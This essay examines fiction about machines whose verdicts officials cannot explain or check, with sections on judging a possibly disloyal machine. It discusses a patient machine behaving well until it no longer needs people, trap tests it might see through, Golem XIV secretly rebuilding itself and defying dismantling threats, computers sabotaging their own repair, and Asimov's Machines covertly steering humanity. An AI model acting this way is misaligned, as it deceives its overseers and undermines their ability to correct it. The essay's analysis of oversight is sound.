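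A drawback of Finch's design is that even an honest official can't ask about anyone. A useful answer to "Why this man?" would have to include some of his calls and movements. Finch could have built the Machine to give reasons only for people it had already named, which would have exposed a few people's lives and kept everyone else's private. But the government would then have seen a sample of what the Machine could find out, and would have had a motive to demand more.

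The Machine sends the numbers from ordinary cases, which the government calls irrelevant, to Finch and his partner John Reese, a former CIA agent. A number doesn't show whether its owner is about to commit a violent act or suffer one, so they have to investigate each person before they know whom to stop. The relevant numbers, which concern terrorism, go to government agents who kill people.

The episode "Relevance", first broadcast in February 2013, follows two of those agents. Sameen Shaw does the fighting, and Michael Cole handles surveillance and hacking. Their handler, Wilson, gives them numbers that they believe come from a Pentagon group called "Research". Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2013) adds that they have been told the information comes from Guantanamo Bay, where the United States holds terrorism suspects. Both claims could be part of one cover story, if Research is supposed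 to question the prisoners. Such a story would work well because agents wouldn't expect to visit the source and might prefer not to picture it.

The story doesn't fit the results. The same review quotes a line from the episode that torture almost never produces good information, yet the numbers have apparently always been right. Shaw takes their accuracy as proof that Research is infallible, while Cole begins to suspect that the information comes from somewhere else.

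Cole also has doubts about the case of Daniel Aquino, an engineer the pair killed partly on the evidence of a payment that seemed to come from the militant group Hezbollah. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Cole has discovered that the US government made the payment, and he is convinced that Aquino was innocent and that the government framed him.

Cole thinks that Research is too accurate for its supposed source and also that it was wrong about Aquino. Both could be true if the source is excellent but somebody between it and the agents can add a name. If verdicts came with reasons, that person would have to invent a plot with accomplices and dates that the agents could check. Since the agents get only a number, he needs just nine digits and perhaps one misleading payment, and they will trust the number because so many earlier ones were correct. The Machine may instead have named Aquino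 for a reason that nobody passed on, and Cole can't tell from the number which explanation is right.

Cole asks about a killing, and his employers decide to kill both him and his fellow agent, Shaw. They kill Cole. According to Doux Reviews, the official in charge won't let anyone even suspect that the Machine exists. Finch built the Machine so that officials could not misuse its information about citizens, but officials use the secrecy around it to get rid of Cole. Shaw, who had defended Research, survives because the Machine has also sent her number and Cole's to Finch and Reese, who help her fake her death.

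Both pairs therefore work from the same kind of output, a number. Reese responds to one by asking questions, while Shaw prepares to kill because people, not the Machine, have told her that the number belongs to a terrorist.

The series later introduces a rival computer, Samaritan. According to TV Tropes, Finch's old classmate Arthur Claypool was building it for the National Security Agency to do the same job, and the government dropped it only because Finch finished first. After a private company revives it, Samaritan gives its agents direct orders, such as where to go and whom to kill. Reese, who is given only a number, may learn after a day of watching that its owner is the victim, but an agent ordered to shoot someone has no such time to investigate. Shaw was hardly better off than Samaritan's agents, because her superiors had already turned the number into an order.

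Grondin and Hogue (2023), in *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance*, treat the series as a cautionary tale about the future of the national security state, in which big data and artificial intelligence come to direct security work. They also treat the series itself as a media technology of surveillance. Grondin's earlier *Publicizing the US National Security State through Entertainment* (2014) opens with narration from the second season, in which Finch tells viewers that the government has a secret system that spies on them every hour of every day.

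"Relevance" supports the reading as a cautionary tale, and it warns about the government more than the computer. Most of the series is less of a warning, because the surveillance saves someone's life nearly every week. MediaCommons' *Terror TV and Person of Interest* similarly complains that the series fetishises the data mining and visual surveillance that let its heroes rescue people, although it also finds the show's view of inescapable surveillance far from cheerful. Viewers see over a hundred numbers, and almost all of them involve a real threat. After a few seasons, viewers have as much reason as Shaw to think the source is infallible.

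### A gun that reads a score

*Psycho-Pass* takes place in Japan in 2112. The Sibyl System assigns people their jobs and measures their minds. It takes in readings from street scanners and drones, along with routine checks at schools, workplaces and hospitals. It puts out a colour, which shows how stressed a person is, and a number called the Crime Coefficient, which is supposed to show how likely he is to commit a crime. The police carry a weapon called a Dominator, which reads the coefficient of whomever they aim it at:

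| Crime Coefficient | What the Dominator does |
|---|---|
| Under 100 | Keeps the trigger locked |
| 100 to 299 | Fires a shot that paralyses |
| 300 or more | Fires a shot that kills |

Anyone above the normal range is a "latent criminal", whom the police can lock up before he has done anything. Nakamura (2017), in *Emancipation in postmodernity*, points out that the Dominator, not the person holding it, determines whether to paralyse or kill. She adds that the system requires citizens to trust it as perfect although they can know little about it. Most citizens are content with this. Cervelli (2025), in *Mindless happiness*, argues that they have given up thinking critically about their society in exchange for a stable life, and that they keep dealing with the same situations without solving anything.

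The first episode shows how much an officer can still decide. Akane Tsunemori, a new inspector, joins the hunt for a man with a high coefficient who has taken a woman hostage. The woman is so terrified that her own coefficient rises to the level at which the weapon kills. When a colleague, Shinya Kogami, takes aim at the hostage, Tsunemori stops him with a paralysing shot and then talks to the woman until her score falls. The hostage had done nothing wrong. Her score measured her fear correctly, but under the thresholds that fear counted as a danger to others.

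Tsunemori's paralysing shot stops Kogami, a trained policeman with a weapon in his hands. Such a shot would presumably also stop someone with a coefficient of 350. If so, the lethal setting isn't necessary to prevent the crime, and Sibyl must have some other reason for killing such people, which nobody explains to the officers.

An officer in *Psycho-Pass* who wonders about this takes a risk, because the scanners measure her too. Inspectors fear that their work will raise their coefficients. Kogami was an inspector until a colleague's murder raised his coefficient and the bureau demoted him to Enforcer, one of the latent criminals who hunt other latent criminals under an inspector's supervision. If an officer's doubts distress her enough, her coefficient rises without anyone having to find out what she is thinking. In *Person of Interest*, by contrast, a superior has to notice that Cole is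 asking questions and send someone to kill him.

Shogo Makishima, the murderer Kogami is hunting, is "criminally asymptomatic", meaning his coefficient stays low whatever he does. When he holds one of Tsunemori's friends captive in front of her, her Dominator won't fire at him. He throws her an ordinary shotgun, which would fire regardless of his coefficient, but she can't bring herself to kill him, and he murders her friend while she watches.

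In *Psycho-Pass*, the Sibyl System's scans miss the people the police most need to catch, because the scans measure distress and someone like Makishima can kill without feeling any. Counting crimes wouldn't easily reveal the fault, because if the police identify killers by their scores, they will be slow to suspect someone whose score is low.

Sibyl is a network of human brains taken from the criminally asymptomatic. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Psycho-Pass* reports the argument that their sociopathy helps to offset the system's weaknesses. The brains invite Makishima to join them, but he refuses, saying he would rather play in the game than umpire it. The Enforcer Shusei Kagari also discovers what Sibyl is, but the head of the bureau, an artificial body that the brains control, kills him before he can tell anyone.

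Tsunemori learns it too, and goes on working for Sibyl. She no longer trusts the system but obeys it because she thinks society could not hold together without it. The writer Gen Urobuchi, whom Nakamura quotes, says the series is about people whom control has saved and made happy, and about the distortions this creates. He says it isn't a critique of a controlled society.

*Law and Algorithmic Futures in Psycho-Pass* (Siddiqui, 2026), a legal analysis in the journal *Law, Technology and Humans*, is more critical of Sibyl. It starts with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1897 described law as a prediction of what the courts will do. Sibyl predicts what people will do instead, which makes courts unnecessary. It judges the person and carries out the sentence through the officer's gun, called a Dominator. Siddiqui contrasts this with ordinary law, which leaves room for people to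 disagree, to break a rule and sometimes to get it changed. Unlike a Dominator, a trial also requires someone to state the reasons for a conviction while there is still time to dispute them.

Siddiqui compares Sibyl with predictive policing, in which real police forces use statistics to estimate where crime is likely or who may commit it. Such systems can treat arrest records as records of crime. If officers patrol one street twice as often as another, they will probably make more arrests there, and a program that learns from those arrests will send them back. He also finds a self-fulfilling prophecy in the first episode, where the hunted man decides he may as well commit his crime because Sibyl has already settled his future. Asimov's story has a self-fulfilling prophecy too, but Multivac causes it on purpose.

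The comparison is limited because Sibyl measures an individual's mind, and most of its readings seem to be accurate measurements of stress. Critics of real systems usually complain about bad data, but *Psycho-Pass* suggests that good data wouldn't be enough, since the readings for the hostage and for Makishima may both have been correct.

### Who could have explained

The three machines keep their reasons from officials in different ways, which Burrell's distinction between secrecy, lack of training and complexity helps to separate.

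Multivac is opaque because it is so complex. Othman, who has worked with it for most of his life, says its reactions have become those of a living thing.

In *Person of Interest*, Finch hides the Machine's workings from the government, and the government hides the Machine's existence from its own agents. A congressional committee could end the government's secret by telling the agents Shaw and Cole that Research is a computer. It could not easily end Finch's, because he has also hidden his own existence from the government. Even Finch might struggle to explain why the Machine produced a particular number, but he could at least tell Cole whether it had produced Aquino's.

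People assume that Sibyl is an advanced technology judging them by methods they could not follow. They would be much less willing to obey if they knew that it was a group of sociopaths. The bureau keeps the judges' identity secret and could reveal it with a photograph, but that wouldn't explain why one woman's score is 290 and another's 310. The joined brains may be no better than other people at explaining how they reach a judgment.

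Learning to program would have helped almost none of these officials. Othman needed to remember a filing rule, Cole needed an honest superior, and Tsunemori needed permission to trust what she saw.

A machine that shows its reasons can still be a frightening judge. In Timur Bekmambetov's film *Mercy*, released in January 2026, a Los Angeles detective is accused of murdering his wife and tried by an AI judge he once championed. He can see the evidence and search for more, but he has only ninety minutes to prove his innocence. He has more chance to answer than Manners did, but most real defendants are better off. In an ordinary criminal court, the prosecution has to prove guilt, and the accused doesn't have to solve the case within a time limit.

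### Whether the person who fires is responsible

People usually excuse someone who has caused harm if he had no choice, or if he didn't know what he was doing and could not reasonably have found out. Officials who act on an unexplained verdict might try either excuse.

The people who carry out the computer's verdicts in these stories can't convincingly claim that they had no choice. Nakamura stresses that the police are not fully in charge of the Dominator, whereas Siddiqui stresses that a human still decides to fire it, which gives officers what he calls a sliver of autonomy. They are describing different decisions. An officer can't choose how much harm a shot will do, but she chooses whether to shoot, when, and at whom, and Tsunemori made all three choices in her first case. Shaw has even more freedom because her gun has no lock.

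The excuse works better for an officer who fails to act. Tsunemori was not to blame when the Dominator locked and she could not fire it at Makishima. Once she had the shotgun, she could choose whether to shoot, and her best remaining excuse was that killing a man is hard. A government that gives its police only lockable weapons takes away some of their power to do wrong and some of their responsibility for the people they can't save.

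Ignorance excuses some of these people completely. Ben Manners is sixteen and trying to help his father, and Othman says at once that the government should release the family and pay them compensation. In one of the 2019 *Psycho-Pass* films, the military officer Teppei Sugo is deceived into dropping chemical weapons on his comrades. He believes he is delivering supplies, but the weapons kill the whole unit.

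Officials who receive a bare verdict are in a different position, because they know that they haven't been told the reasons. Suppose one pilot is told that a crate contains food, and another is told not to ask what it contains. If both crates turn out to hold poison, the second pilot is more to blame, because he agreed to drop anything at all. Shaw was somewhere between the two when she killed Aquino. Someone had told her that he was a terrorist and cited a payment as evidence, but she knew that she had no idea how Research chose its names.

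Acting on unexplained advice is not always wrong. A nurse may give a drug without knowing how it works, but she knows what it is for, can see whether the patient is getting worse, and can call the doctor. If the patient's lips turn blue and she keeps giving the drug, not knowing how it works doesn't excuse her.

The officials in these stories also get signs of trouble that they could understand without knowing how the machine works. Othman sees the probability rise whenever he acts, Cole finds that a payment came from the wrong sender, and Tsunemori finds herself aiming her gun at a weeping hostage. It seems fair to hold officials responsible for how they respond to such signs, even if nobody could expect them to judge the machine's reasoning. By that standard Cole did well, and Othman did badly until he thought of the son. Shaw's responsibility grew the night Cole told her about the payment,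 because she could no longer assume that every number was right.

How sure an official needs to be also depends on what he is about to do. A 15 per cent chance of murder may justify watching a man for a day, but it could not justify shooting him. Computation can't settle where the threshold for shooting should be. Suppose that a coefficient of 300 meant an 80 per cent chance that the target would kill one bystander, and that shooting him dead were the only way to prevent it. The shot would end one life for certain and save 0.8 of a life on average. Whoever set the threshold there would have to value the target's life at less than four-fifths of the bystander's. An officer who fires at 300 acts on that moral judgment, even if nobody has told her about it.

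The people who arranged things so that nobody could ask why are also responsible. The government that lied to Shaw about Research is more to blame for Aquino's death than she is, and Finch is a little to blame, since he knew that the agents would get numbers without reasons. Blaming them doesn't clear Shaw, because several people can each be seriously to blame for one death.

In the third season of *Psycho-Pass*, a secret organisation called the Bifrost bets on social and political events and then makes them happen. It breaks the work into small tasks, which pass down through several layers to civilians, many of them vulnerable immigrants, who barely know what they are part of. The planners are as responsible as if they had done every task themselves, but Sibyl looks for guilty feelings, and the civilians have none. Their colours therefore don't change, and Sibyl detects nothing.

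Sibyl even punishes people for feeling responsible. When Sugo learns what he dropped, his grief and guilt raise his Crime Coefficient, and he becomes an Enforcer. A pilot who felt neither would have kept his rank. Officers who want to stay inspectors therefore have a reason not to think about the people they have shot, even though any restraint in using the weapon depends on these officers.

Some officials hold back from carrying out a verdict even when they don't know the reasons for it. In *Psycho-Pass 3: First Inspector* (2020), Sibyl sets aside its own rules and orders Inspector Arata Shindo to kill a dangerous criminal, Koichi Azusawa. Azusawa, who worships Sibyl, urges Shindo to obey. Shindo refuses, arguing that nobody may take away a person's right to atone, and Sibyl accepts an arrest instead. Shindo never learns how Sibyl reached its verdict, but he can see that Azusawa could be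 arrested rather than killed.

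## How characters try to check the machine

Few officials can see an alternative to the machine's order as clearly as Inspector Shindo could. Before they obey or refuse, they want to find out whether the machine is right, and there are five obvious ways to try:

| Check | Work | Why it fails there |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the machine to explain | "The Evitable Conflict" | The Machine replies that the matter "admits of no explanation" |
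| Inspect its parts | *Colossus* | The lock that keeps out spies also keeps out Forbin, who designed the computer |
| Verify its data | "The Machine That Won the War" | Henderson swaps bad figures for plausible ones, so they no longer look wrong |
| Consult a second machine | *Vulcan's Hammer* | Vulcan 2 secretly started the rebellion on which it advises Dill |
| Judge it by its results | *Person of Interest* | The numbers have been right so often that Shaw doesn't question the one for Aquino |

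Better office rules would have prevented some of these failures. For example, a record of Henderson's changes would have exposed them. But no rule can ensure that a machine's explanation of itself is truthful.

A second machine helps only if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If two machines each get 5 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same question only 0.25 per cent of the time. If both rely on the same faulty records, the figure could be as high as 5 per cent. They may also share an interest, as Colossus and its Soviet counterpart do once they are linked. An official learns more when the machines disagree, because at least one must be wrong. But someone who heard one thing from Finch's Machine and the opposite from its rival, Samaritan, would still need some other reason to believe either.

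### Fifty good years

Officials rely most on results, since anyone can see whether the harvest came in. Good results are strong evidence that a machine is competent, but may be no evidence of what it is trying to achieve.

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows why. It is easiest to state in odds, meaning the probability that a suspicion is true divided by the probability that it is false:

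odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by its probability if the suspicion is false.

An official might think there is a 1 per cent chance that his machine is disloyal. A loyal machine would have a 99 per cent chance of delivering a good year, since it could still have bad luck. A disloyal machine that planned to serve well until it could do without people would have the same chance. Because a good year is equally likely either way, it should not change the official's suspicion, and after fifty good years he should still put the chance of disloyalty at 1 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, since none of the stories includes any.

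With the same invented numbers, he can work out what fifty good years do rule out. Here are three suspicions, each of which starts at 1 per cent when he weighs it separately against the possibility that the machine is loyal and competent:

| Suspicion | Chance of a good year if it is true | Suspicion after fifty good years |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is incompetent | 0.50 | Practically zero |
| It is disloyal and impatient | 0.90 | About 0.009% |
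| It is disloyal and patient | 0.99 | 1% |

An official who had never separated these three worries would feel much safer after fifty years, and he would be partly right. But he might not notice that the remaining worry is the most serious.

Multivac comes close to this case. After half a century it has almost ended murder, and nobody could have guessed from the crime figures that it wanted to die. It may even have served sincerely for most of that time, because a machine's aims can change without any change in its work.

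The stakes also rise while the characters' suspicion stays the same. If a betrayal in the machine's first year would kill a thousand people, a 1 per cent chance of it means ten deaths on average. After fifty years of growing dependence, a betrayal might kill a million, and the same 1 per cent chance would mean ten thousand deaths.

To shift the odds, the official needs evidence that one kind of machine is more likely to produce than the other. Vulcan 3's secret weapons are such evidence. If a loyal machine had a 0.1 per cent chance of building them and a disloyal one a 20 per cent chance, the likelihood ratio would be 200. Finding them would then raise a 1 per cent suspicion of disloyalty to about 67 per cent, but only after the machine was already armed.

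A character could test the machine by giving it a chance to misbehave that seems safe to take, such as a control left unguarded as if by accident. Good behaviour would count in its favour, but only if the machine believed the chance was real. A disloyal machine that recognised the trap would also behave perfectly, and officials who believe it knows more than any human can't be confident that they have fooled it.

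Characters might do better to ask the machine for something that would damage its plans if it were disloyal, even if it knew it was being tested, such as training people to do its work or giving up control of its power supply. A loyal machine might have good reasons to object to either, so a refusal wouldn't prove much, but it would at least be some evidence of disloyalty.

### Deep Thought and the missing question

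In three other works, the characters do get an answer or an explanation, and it doesn't help them.

In *The Answer to Life, The Universe, and Everything*, an extract from the comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (Adams, 1979), a race of hyperintelligent beings tired of bickering about the meaning of life builds a computer called Deep Thought to settle the matter. Before anyone connects its data banks, the computer starts from "I think therefore I am" and deduces the existence of rice pudding and income tax.

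Two programmers, Lunkwill and Fook, ask the computer Deep Thought for "the Answer". When it asks what they want the answer to, they reply with life, the universe and everything. The calculation takes seven and a half million years. On the day it ends, a speaker promises a cheering crowd that nobody will ever again wake up wondering who they are, and Deep Thought then gives the answer as forty-two.

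Deep Thought says it checked its answer, forty-two, very thoroughly, and the novel gives no reason to think it made a mistake. In a passage that LitCharts' *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to the Galaxy* quotes, Loonquawl, one of the two men chosen from birth to hear the answer, protests that they had asked the Great Question. But life, the universe and everything is a topic, and nobody had said what they wanted to know about it, so nobody can tell whether forty-two is right or what to do about it.

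If a city asks how many grain ships it needs before winter and the answer is forty-two, it can use that answer. It can also check it by counting its people and the sacks that fit in a hold. Loonquawl can't use or check Deep Thought's forty-two because he doesn't know what question it answers, and more information about the computer's circuits wouldn't change that.

The programmers had a warning at the start, when the computer had to ask them what they meant. They could have stopped and tried to write down how they would recognise a good answer. Wiener's complaint about people with plenty of know-how and little "know-what" applies to them. It also applies to an official who asks a machine for the best policy but can't say best for whom, or by what measure. He may get a precise and correct instruction without knowing what problem it solves.

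According to KidzSearch's *42 (answer)*, the people who receive the answer 42 don't know what to tell the public, so they ask Deep Thought for the question. Deep Thought can't work it out, but it can help design a greater computer that will, with living beings as part of the calculation. This computer is the Earth, and its program takes ten million years, even longer than they waited for the first answer. In the novel, a construction fleet demolishes the Earth five minutes before the program is due to finish.

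### Golem XIV lectures its makers

Deep Thought gives its makers one number, whereas the computer in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* explains itself for years. Lem wrote the work in stages. Telltale Books dates the foreword to 1973 in *Foreword (Golem XIV)* and the afterword to 1981 in *Afterword (Golem XIV)*.

Lem's "Golem XIV", published in English in *Imaginary Magnitude*, takes the form of an edition of a computer's lectures, with comments by people who knew the computer. In the story, the American government has spent 276 billion dollars on computers that were supposed to take over military strategy, and eventually political and economic leadership. The government tries nearly every check in the table.

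Characters first judge the machine by its results. Professor Eldon Patch warns that such a computer may come to question every principle its builders gave it, and may find a roundabout way to resist orders it can't openly refuse. Officials ridicule him, and one prototype after another passes its tests. A computer with "unimpeachable morals" withstands every attempt to subvert it. Golem VI commands the Atlantic alliance's manoeuvres and defeats a staff of the finest West Point graduates.

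When the staff show Golem XIV the annual plans for nuclear attack, it announces that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or in America's position in the world. It doesn't change its mind even when they threaten to dismantle it. The earlier tests may have been sound, but they were done on less intelligent machines, whose obedience was weak evidence that a more intelligent one would obey.

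Golem XIV had also been rebuilding itself without telling anyone. It tells a congressional committee that it was following Daedalus, the craftsman in Greek myth who never told King Minos that feathers and wax could make wings, and then used them to escape. But Golem XIV is a poor example of a traitor that waits before acting, because it refused openly the first time it saw the plans.

The Pentagon lends the computer to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where scientists try to learn about it from instruments. In the visitors' instructions, Lem describes three dials on the conference room wall that show how much power Golem is using, how much of Golem is taking part in the conversation, and how many other jobs it is doing. According to the instructions, visitors shouldn't read too much into the dials, because low power does not mean a less intelligent answer, just as a doctor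 couldn't work out a chess player's next move from his pulse. The scientists can't rely on the original plans either, because Golem has changed its own structure so often.

There is also a second, more powerful computer, Honest Annie, but it stopped responding to people after nine months of education. Golem tries several times to communicate with Annie and is disappointed with the results. If Golem ever did vouch for Annie, people would have no other evidence to rely on.

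Golem's lectures are still the best source about Golem, but Golem itself says they are limited. It compares talking to people to giving birth to a leviathan through the eye of a needle, which is possible if the leviathan is small enough, but then it looks like a flea. In its first lecture, Golem admits that it couldn't fit its proofs into human language, so it stated only its conclusions.

According to an imaginary encyclopedia in the same volume, a single sentence in the language that Golem mostly uses would take about 135 years to say in a human language. Nobody could shorten the translation without first understanding it, which would require hearing all of it. Every listener would die before the end, so this is an extreme case of opacity as Humphreys defines it.

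At first, almost every day, Golem would suddenly become too difficult for the scientists to follow, which they called its "escape". Later it learned to stay at a level they could follow, which made the conversations easier but left them less able to tell when it had omitted something. They could then benefit from its knowledge without ever acquiring it themselves. Golem says that people who accepted such benefits would become wards, like children who never grow up.

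Listeners who can't follow Golem's proofs also can't separate its insights from its mistakes. A machine may be far more intelligent than its audience and still be wrong about something they understand well. Lem, who created Golem, says he shares many of its views about the accidental creation of man but not its opinion that human emotions are redundant.

Terrorists who want to blow up the computers learn the most from watching them. On one attempt the brakes of their truck jam, and on another a radio transmitter breaks. Two of them then fall ill with meningitis, a fire burns their replacements, and a dynamite explosion kills four. A physicist in the group notices that the incidents are getting worse and happening farther and farther from the Institute, and concludes that they aren't accidents.

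Such a series of accidents can shift the odds towards the computers being dangerous, because it would seldom happen around harmless ones. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, since people who load dynamite into trucks risk explosions anyway. Richard Popp, the scientist who writes the afterword, believes that one of the computers was responsible. He suspects Annie because he thinks Golem would have been subtle enough to leave no pattern, and by that reasoning the absence of a pattern would not have cleared Golem.

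One night both computers use extra power for a few minutes and then go silent for good. A month later, investigators find worn contacts and weak radioactivity. Most of them think the machines did the damage deliberately to prevent repairs. Despite all the lectures, the scientists still don't know what Golem was doing that night or why.

### Translations from cleverer people

Ted Chiang's "Catching Crumbs from the Table" has a similar gap in understanding but no machine. Chiang (2000) published the story in *Nature* as an editorial from a future journal. According to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*, he renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science" for his 2002 collection.

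The superior minds are metahumans, people who received a gene therapy as embryos. They share their findings directly from brain to brain, which ordinary humans can't do. Human journals print translations, which puzzle even the most brilliant readers. Nobody has sent the journal a report of original research for twenty-five years.

The scientists in this story don't govern anyone, but they have much of what the officials in other stories lack. Metahumans publish a great deal, and there is no sign that they are hostile to humans or competing with them. Humans still don't understand metahuman knowledge, so openness and goodwill are not enough here to make superior knowledge understandable.

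Those who haven't left science have taken up hermeneutics, the interpretation of texts. They study the translations, take metahuman devices apart to find out how they work, and observe metahuman laboratories from a distance. One group is trying to interpret the neutrinos from a huge particle collider under the Gobi Desert. Their portable detector is itself a metahuman device, and they don't know how it works, so they have to study the metahumans' work with metahuman equipment they can't check.

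They have had at least one clear success. A scholar called Humphries worked out the meaning of some papers on histocompatibility genetics, the study of the genes that affect whether a body accepts a transplant, and experiments have confirmed the interpretation. Checking by results works here because a claim about tissue predicts what will happen in a laboratory, regardless of who made the claim or why. There is also no risk that the tissue is behaving well only until it is strong enough to rebel, as a machine might.

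However, the papers were ten years old, so a minister who relied on this method would carry out other orders for ten years before his scholars confirmed the reasoning behind one.

Critics in the story call hermeneutics, the human study of metahuman work, a waste of time, like studying how to smelt bronze when steel tools are available. The editorial replies that hermeneutics adds to what humans know, and that humans may notice uses that don't occur to metahumans, such as, perhaps, a therapy that gradually raises an adult's intelligence to the metahuman level. This is a good argument for continuing to study metahuman work, but it doesn't show that humans could audit that work in general.

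The editorial ends by reminding readers that the humans who invented the technology behind metahumans were no smarter than people are now. That is comforting, but inventing a technology doesn't ensure that people will understand later versions of it. In "The Evitable Conflict", mathematicians designed the first brain in the series, and their successors couldn't understand the tenth.

### Three ways an explanation can fail

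When an official asks a machine to explain a decision, he may get no explanation, one he can't verify, or one he can't understand. Each of these failures needs a different remedy.

A character who asks the machine or its keepers for an explanation may get nothing useful, as with the Machine's reply about steel and Honest Annie's silence. If the machine itself is silent, no court can make it answer, and the character can only test what it does.

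Byerley can easily follow Calvin's account of the Machines, but he has no way to find out whether it is true. Greater intelligence would not necessarily help him, because he lacks independent facts. If a machine orders a steelworks to close because the local ore will run out in March, the minister can send a geologist to check. If the reason is that people will be happier a century from now, he can understand it just as well but can't send anyone to check it.

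An explanation may be complete, honest and true even if the listener can't understand it. Golem's original proofs and the metahuman papers may be examples. More time or training sometimes helps, as it helped Humphries, but some listeners will never understand.

Burrell's three kinds of opacity concern why a person can't see how a machine works. They don't quite cover the unverifiable explanation, which anyone can follow but which may still be doubtful. Someone who has heard Calvin's theory no longer finds the Machines mysterious, although he may know no more about them than before.

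When Golem simplifies its ideas for an audience, they can examine the simplified version but can't tell whether it still matches the original. An official who insists on a one-page summary in plain words therefore gets reasons he can understand but can't verify.

He could recover part of what he lost by choosing steps of the full argument at random and having specialists check each one. If a tenth of the steps were false, twenty checks would find at least one false step about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). But this works only if a specialist can judge each step separately. A deliberately misleading argument might also need only one false step in a thousand, which twenty checks would miss about 98 per cent of the time.

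## Whether it is right to obey a wiser machine

Officials who can't check a machine may still think they ought to obey it. In "The Evitable Conflict", Susan Calvin tells Byerley that the Machines' control of the future may be wonderful. In the Culture novels, a series that began in 1987, trillions of people live happily under computers far cleverer than they are. The case for obedience in such stories is short:

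1. The machine chooses better than officials do.
2. People should follow whoever chooses better.
3. So officials should obey the machine.

Both premises seem reasonable in small matters. A driver in a strange city usually does well to follow a navigation program, even if she has no idea how it picks a route. But she chose the destination, will soon see whether she has arrived, and isn't making anyone else go there. Often none of this is true of an official who obeys a governing machine.

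### Better at what?

People can use the argument for obeying a wiser machine only if they already know that the machine chooses better. A long record of good results is some evidence of skill, but it doesn't prove good aims. Even if the aims are good, "better" depends on a standard, and the standard changes halfway through "The Evitable Conflict".

Byerley at first judges the Machines by whether they provide enough steel and prevent unemployment and war, which he can see for himself. Calvin then asks him how people could know what the ultimate good of humanity involves. She suggests that technical civilisation may have caused more misery than it removed, and that a farming world with fewer people might be better. If so, the Machines must move humanity towards that world, preferably without saying so, because people think that whatever they are used to is good and would fight the change.

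Suppose that the 3.3 billion people in the story have an average happiness of 6 out of 10, and that a farming world would have 1 billion people with an average of 8. The farming world has the higher average, but the existing world has more total happiness (19.8 billion points against 8 billion). Even if a machine measured everybody's happiness perfectly, somebody would still have to decide whether the average or the total determines which world is better, and skill at running steelworks doesn't qualify anyone to make that moral choice.

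Byerley can see whether the Machines give people what they want, but he has almost no evidence that the Machines can judge what people should want.

A defender could answer that people often learn what is good for them from someone wiser. A child who hated piano lessons may be grateful for them at thirty. So perhaps the test is whether people would approve of the change afterwards. That test works for piano lessons because the teacher didn't form all of the child's other opinions. If the Machines spent a century bringing everyone up to love a caste system, people would approve of it, but their approval would show only that the upbringing had worked.

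### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund argues that the second premise would be false even if the first were true. According to a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he accepts that political questions have true answers and that some citizens know more of them than others, but he denies that knowing more justifies giving those citizens power over the rest. The post's writer gives the example of a sister-in-law who is a dietitian and knows better than the writer what the writer should eat, but who would have no right to lock the refrigerator.

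Estlund defended this view in an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, who has more faith in economists than in voters. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough to justify ruling, deciding whether Catholics had a right to rule would only require deciding whether Catholicism was true. And if the Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide. Similarly, the Machines in Asimov's story are the only judges of whether they are right.

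Estlund thinks a principle connecting expertise to authority is missing. He proposes that expertise justifies authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable across a wide range of views that are neither crazy nor vicious, including many that are mistaken. He doubts that any division of people into those who know and those who don't would pass this test. Educated people, for instance, may share a bias that nobody has thought to look for. A citizen's suspicion of such a bias only has to be reasonable, not proven.

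Caplan answers in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is a far more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us", and that general acceptability looks close to a circular defence of democracy. In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he adds that majorities boss people about without knowing better, and that a panel of economists that stops voters from imposing a tariff is protecting consumers from other people's orders. Estlund accepts in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities are bosses too, but says that bosses can be legitimate and that his question sometimes has a good answer.

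Caplan's point is a strong argument against anyone who thinks majority rule needs no justification, but it gives less support to rule by the machine. If neither knowledge nor a majority is enough on its own to justify power, the machine's supporters still have to find something that is.

Nearly everyone in these stories accepts the machine, but this doesn't show that it passes Estlund's test, even if economists fail it. The test is whether people could reasonably object, and they may fail to object only because they don't know what is going on. Calvin says the Machines hide their direction of the future because people would be unhappy to learn of it, which is fairly good evidence that many people wouldn't accept it.

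The word "follow" in the second premise also covers two different acts. A factory owner who takes the Machine's advice about his own factory follows it as the driver follows her navigation program. A minister who closes other people's factories on its advice is using public power, so Estlund's question applies to him. But he also has more reason than the factory owner to take good advice, because other people lose their jobs if he ignores it out of pride.

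Anne Jeffrey, who defends a limited form of rule by experts, argues that specialised institutions could hold power without undermining political inclusion if their directives always left citizens several options they could act on. Under that condition, a machine might propose three ways to balance the budget and let parliament pick. This leaves some moral choices to people, provided that they can tell the options apart, which the voters in Alfvén's *The Tale of the Big Computer* can't.

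### Decisions that nobody can follow

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) builds on Estlund's argument. Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. He is thinking of officials who adopt a system because it is faster and more accurate than they are, not of computers that seize power, so his argument fits stories about deference well.

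He is concerned with legitimacy, the property that public decisions need if they are to have rightful authority over people's lives. His argument runs:

1. Legitimate ways of making decisions must allow people to take part in them and to comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits both.
3. Such reliance is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers understand that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything unless the algorithm plots their route. He fears that public decision-making could go the same way, from systems that are easy to follow to ones that nobody can understand.

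The example is less worrying than he suggests. When a worker reaches the right shelf, she sees whether the book is there, so she checks the system every few minutes without understanding it. A citizen whose tax return a program has picked for investigation can't check the program's choice this way.

Danaher says it isn't enough to tell that citizen that the program picks likely tax evaders. A state that respects people as moral equals can't coerce them based only on a general assurance that its system gets good results. They must be able to examine and dispute the factors the system uses, though not every technical detail.

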